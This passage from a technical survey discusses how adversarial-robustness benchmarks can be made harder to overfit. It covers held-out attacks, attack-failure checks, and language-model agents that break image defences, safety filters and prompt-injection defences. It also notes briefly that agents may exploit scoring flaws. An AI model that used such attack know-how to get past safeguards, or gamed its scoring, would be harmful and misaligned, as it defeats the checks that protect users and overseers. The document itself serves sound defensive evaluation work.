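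It is less clear whether training on several attacks helps against new ones. Kang and colleagues found that adding attacks to the training did not easily improve on ℓ2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues later reported that the meta-noise generator scored 51.1% on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark without training on any of the core attacks. They compare this with 21.4% for an ℓ2-trained model, but another of their tables lists an ℓ2-trained model at 45.8%. The generator's listed clean accuracy, 88.9%, also matches the version that Dai and colleagues describe as using extra data. Plain ℓ∞ training reached 51.5% with 50 million synthetic images. Extra data may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of training on several attacks.

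Researchers could use the 19 published attacks to test directly whether training on a broad suite produces general robustness. They could train one model on the eight core attacks and another on ℓ2 alone, with the same network and images, and compare them on the other 11 attacks using several search methods. If the robustness is general, the first model should also do better on those 11. If it does better only on the core eight, its UA2 score reflects overfitting to the suite.

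## Benchmark designs that make overfitting harder

Organisers can hide some attacks from the people who design defences, change the attacks over time, or have someone attack each defence individually. These benchmarks all rely on attacks that work, so organisers also need to know whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is faulty.

### Held-out attacks and the gap test

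Suppose a benchmark publishes some families of patch attack and holds others out, and a defence has 80% robust accuracy on the published families but 45% on the held-out ones. The public score overstates the defence's robust accuracy against the held-out attacks by 35 points. This gap alone doesn't show overfitting, because the held-out attacks may be stronger.

The organisers can find out by running all the attacks on an undefended model and on a second defence. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented figures for robust accuracy in percent.

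| Model | Known families | Held-out families, case 1 | Held-out families, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence under test | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| Second defence | 65 | 61 | 33 |
| Undefended model | 30 | 28 | 4 |

In case 1, the other two models do almost as well on the held-out families as on the known ones, so the attacks are about equally strong and only the first defence has a large gap. That defence beats the undefended model by 50 points on known families but by only 17 on held-out ones, so about two thirds of its gain is lost there. In case 2, all three models lose between 26 and 35 points on the held-out families. The defence keeps 41 points of its 50-point gain, and most of its gap comes from the held-out attacks being stronger.

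Neither comparison is enough alone. Some patches do little damage to an undefended detector but a lot to a defended one, as the dog pictures did when SAC was active. The second defence can also mislead if its designers tuned it on the same known families, because both defences would then do worse on the held-out families for the same reason. A crossover test avoids this problem. The organisers train one copy of the defence on the first group of families and another on the second, then test both copies on both groups. If each copy does better on its own group, a difference in strength between the groups can't explain both results.

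The number of held-out families also matters. Suppose the 45% is an average over four families with scores of 70%, 60%, 35% and 15%. Even if these four are a random sample of all patch families, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all families runs from about 5% to 85%, and testing more images would not narrow it much.

Held-out attacks have already exposed weak defences. Adyolo, for example, was weak against the two attacks that APDE left out of its training data. But holding out attacks gives designers fewer to learn from, and organisers can hold out a family of attacks only until they publish it. ImageNet-UA relies on designers to obey its rule against using the core attacks.

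### Signs that an attack has failed

The 80% and the 45% are both upper limits on robustness, and a fault in either set of attacks would distort the gap. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which a gradient attack can fail, with an automatic check for each:

- **Missing gradients:** the gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
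- **Unstable loss:** at 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average.
- **Discarded success:** the attack finds an adversarial image along the way but returns a later one that fails.
- **Unfinished search:** the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
- **Failed transfer:** the altered image fools the substitute model used to compute it, but not the defended model.
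- **Failure without a budget:** the attack fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes.

The third problem affected the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries. The first four problems have routine fixes: BPDA, averaging over noise, returning the best image found, and taking more or larger steps. The last two usually require a new loss or a better substitute model, and Pintor and colleagues consider these changes hard to automate.

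They tested the checks on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be wrongly evaluated. At least one indicator was active in every original evaluation. Fixing the evaluations lowered measured robust accuracy from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, where two indicators were still active. They correctly signalled a remaining flaw in the evaluation, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's robust accuracy to 0%. In two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network, no indicator was active.

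The checks can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues tested six more robust models, five of them from RobustBench, and the attack without a budget failed on at least two of ten images for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but they did not find a stronger attack on any of the six. An attack may get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255. An active indicator is therefore a good reason to investigate a score but not enough to reject it. The absence of active indicators is even weaker grounds for accepting a score. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software testing, which can fix known faults but can't establish that a program has none.

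### How close an attack comes to the best known result

An attack can run without any of these faults and still be weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original authors' code. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful change found by any attack. Together these records form a combined best attack.

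They then plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The optimality score is

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Here A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the combined best attack, and B is the area if attacks had no effect. Each area extends from zero to the budget at which the combined best attack reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and that budget is 10 units, so B = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If A* is 3 and A is 4.2, the score is (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3), or 80%. An attack's final score is its average over several models.

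Only a few attacks did consistently well. Among ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks finds more errors than using any single one.

The same attack could score very differently depending on its implementation. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could look for smaller changes. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, however, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in AdvLib, which uses a different loss by default, scored 97%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* urges testers to audit an implementation before using it. If a benchmark took its known attacks from one library and its held-out attacks from another, a difference like this could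 create a gap between their scores even without overfitting.

AttackBench scores each attack against the best results found by the attacks tested. If all of them miss the same weakness, an attack can score 100% and still be far from the true worst case. It also covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers, so it can't yet rank attacks on patch defences.

### Language-model agents as attackers

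Someone still has to adapt the attack to each defence, which takes expertise and time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can do this work. These agents can run programs, read the results and choose their next step. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a standard limit on how much they can change. The attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the original images.

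Of the benchmark's 75 image defences, 24 come from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published defences as short, readable exercises. The other 51 are real research code. The table gives success rates from the newest version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in July 2025.

| Attacker | Teaching exercises (%) | Real research code (%) |
|---|---|---|
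| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

The two Claude models performed almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Testing them only on the exercises would have hidden most of this difference.

In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of the 40 failures, it couldn't turn the code into a working function that takes an image and returns a prediction. In nine more it couldn't obtain gradients, and only the other 11 came during the attack itself. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old or untidy software, and a benchmark could remove it by requiring designers to submit their defences in a standard format.

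There seems to be no published AutoAdvExBench result for a 2026 model. As of March 2026, the project's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Agents have become much better at programming since Sonnet 3.7 was released, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Claudini* (2026), which studied a different task. Agents wrote general attack algorithms against language models, starting from more than 30 published methods. Against a safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%, even though the agents had developed the new algorithm on other models.

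The 80% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the score of the variant that did best on the held-out requests in a run of 100. The same selection effect inflates the top score on a leaderboard. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole 32.5-point lead.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Good automated testing therefore depends on a collection of working attacks, which AttackBench helps identify. Attack developers need held-out tests too. When a standard tuning program adjusted the old attacks, they kept improving on the targets used for tuning but stopped improving on new ones.

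### Making adaptive tests routine

*Claudini* argues that automated attack research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. But according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), most work on defences for AI agents still uses fixed attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) builds an adaptive attacker into a benchmark for prompt injection. Starting from published attacks, a language model writes new versions based on which ones worked and tries them on the defended system. The only feedback it gets is whether each attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five target models. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacker got past all of those except Progent, which limits the actions the agent may take. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones.

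This attacker has few attempts and no access to the defence's code, so withstanding it is only modest evidence that a defence is robust. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of finding a weakness, the chance of finding at least one would be 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. A benchmark should therefore report how the attacker's success rate changes with the number of attempts. Human attackers can also do better than programs. In one October 2025 comparison, they succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

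Later work has begun to standardise such tests. *APEX* (2026) uses AutoDojo and two similar attacks, tunes each one to a single defence and then keeps the tuned attacks unchanged, so another group could repeat the same test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows up to ten rounds of search and carries nothing over from one defence to the next, so a defence tested late doesn't face a more experienced attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a written protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules and testers measure how much less useful the defended system is than one with no defence.

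Cost is no longer a strong objection to automated tests. In March 2025, using a language model to attack a defence in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Even at the higher price, attacking all 75 defences would have cost about $280, plus the computing time for the attacks.

It is harder to know what an agent's failure is worth. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a defence can be broken, and that the agent breaks 37% of breakable defences. If it fails, the chance that the defence can be broken drops only to

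0.5 × 0.63 / (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5) ≈ 39%

For an agent that breaks 87% of them, the figure would be about 12%. Some of the 51 research defences may be robust, so the agents' success rate on breakable ones could be above 37%. Organisers can measure this rate by adding defences with known weaknesses to the test and publishing how many the agent breaks.

Designers could also tune a defence against a public agent, as they can against AutoAttack. An agent that invents new attacks is harder to anticipate, but a defence that reliably confuses it would still score well. The agent may also exploit flaws in the scoring, which is one reason the *Claudini* experiments allowed people to intervene. A separate program should therefore check that every altered image stays within the budget and fools the defended model.

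Adaptive tests could become a minimum requirement for every defence. Important defences would still need testing by skilled people, because the steps that Pintor and colleagues found hard to automate are often the ones that break an unusual defence.

### Inviting outsiders to attack

Open submission lets anyone who has a stronger attack lower a defence's score. The result is easy to verify for a deterministic model, because anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and that the model gets it wrong, no matter how the attacker found it. RobustBench accepts such results, but a benchmark can't rely on volunteers to submit them. Carlini and colleagues note that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. A minor defence may therefore keep a high score because nobody had a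 reason to attack it.

Organisers could appoint a separate team to attack each defence, because such a team, unlike the designers, gets credit for breaking it. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences designed by others, but they were among the leading experts in the field, so their success may owe more to skill than to independence. A fair comparison would give the same defence to two equally skilled teams to attack, one of which had helped to design it.

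Automated outside attackers may be cheaper than human ones. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defences and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had one coding agent attack a robot's software and another defend it over eight generations. The defender fixed particular failures, but the experiments did not show lasting robustness.

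### Secret tests and reproducibility

In a secret test, researchers submit a defence and the organisers run attacks that no one else has seen. The attack methods need to be secret. Hiding only the images would achieve little, because reusing the CIFAR-10 images has caused little overfitting.

Designers can still learn from the scores. A group that submits 40 equally robust versions of a defence and keeps the best score gains about 6.5 points by chance, as in the earlier example of 40 groups. A limit of three submissions would reduce the gain to 2.5 points.

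Keeping an attack secret also hides mistakes in its code. Researchers discovered the faulty PGD code and the weak version of APGD because both were public. If a secret attack had the same faults, the designer of a defence that scored surprisingly well would have little reason to complain, and nobody else could check. As a compromise, the organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of the attack code at the start and release the code when the test is retired. Outsiders could then confirm that the code had not changed and look for errors, though only after the ranking had influenced people.

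Organisers can also hold out attacks by date, which needs no secrecy. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did something similar for smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited and separately analysed those exploited after the language models' training data ended. For these contracts, three models still produced working exploits worth $4.6 million in total, which they could not have memorised from reports of the original attacks. A patch benchmark could freeze each defence on submission and test it on attacks published later. Later attacks may be stronger, so this test also needs an undefended model and other defences for comparison.

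### Renewal and comparison over time

Benchmarks can regularly replace old tests before designers adapt to them too closely. *SecProbe* (2026) creates new security tasks for coding agents on demand, choosing each one based on how the agent did on earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues plan to add newly published defences to AutoAdvExBench, partly because agents may eventually learn the answers for the old ones from published attacks.

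Renewing a benchmark makes scores harder to compare. A new defence that scores 50% on the second version may be better than an old one that scored 60% on the first, because the old one might score only 45% on the second. Organisers therefore need to rerun old defences on each new version, which is often impossible with research code. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and got the defences from only 46 to work. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. Rerunning defences is much easier when a site stores the trained models in a common format, as RobustBench does.

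A benchmark can be renewed with little computation when the models stay the same. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues store every attack's results, so they can add a new attack and recalculate all the scores without rerunning the old attacks. But the old scores may change, so they should be reported with a date. In the earlier example, if a new attack reduced A* from 3 to 2.5 and B stayed the same, the old attack's score would fall from 80% to 74%, although its own results had not changed.

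### Breadth and cost

Reusing fixed attacks takes little compute. Running eight of APDE's attacks on 11 detectors required 88 optimisations, and the resulting patches can test any number of defences. Adapting each patch to nine defences would take 792 optimisations, or 2,376 with three runs of each to guard against bad luck. At three runs each, every further defence would add 264 optimisations.

Organisers can avoid much of the work of adaptive evaluation by testing in stages. They can first use a fixed suite to eliminate defences that fail against ordinary attacks, since an adaptive attacker would also break them. They can then run automated adaptive attacks on the rest and reserve human experts for the few defences with the highest scores or unusual components. The amount of work saved depends on how many defences the first stage eliminates, and those eliminated early have less precise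 scores.

### Do these designs reduce overfitting?

Held-out attacks and adaptive tests have repeatedly exposed defences whose protection didn't carry over to new attacks, and open submissions have corrected several RobustBench scores. But a benchmark design reduces overfitting only if it leads researchers to build defences that work better outside the benchmark, and none of the six designs seems to have been tested directly for this. Secret attacks, scheduled renewal and separate attack teams have the weakest support, and for patch defences they are still only proposals.

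A competition could test whether keeping attack code secret reduces overfitting by assigning groups at random. Half would receive the attack code, and the other half would receive only scores from the same attacks. The organisers would then test every defence on a third set of attacks that neither half had seen. If final scores varied between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a 5-point benefit from secrecy would take about 126 groups, 63 in each half. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking contains only 98 defences, so a large student competition would be a more realistic setting.
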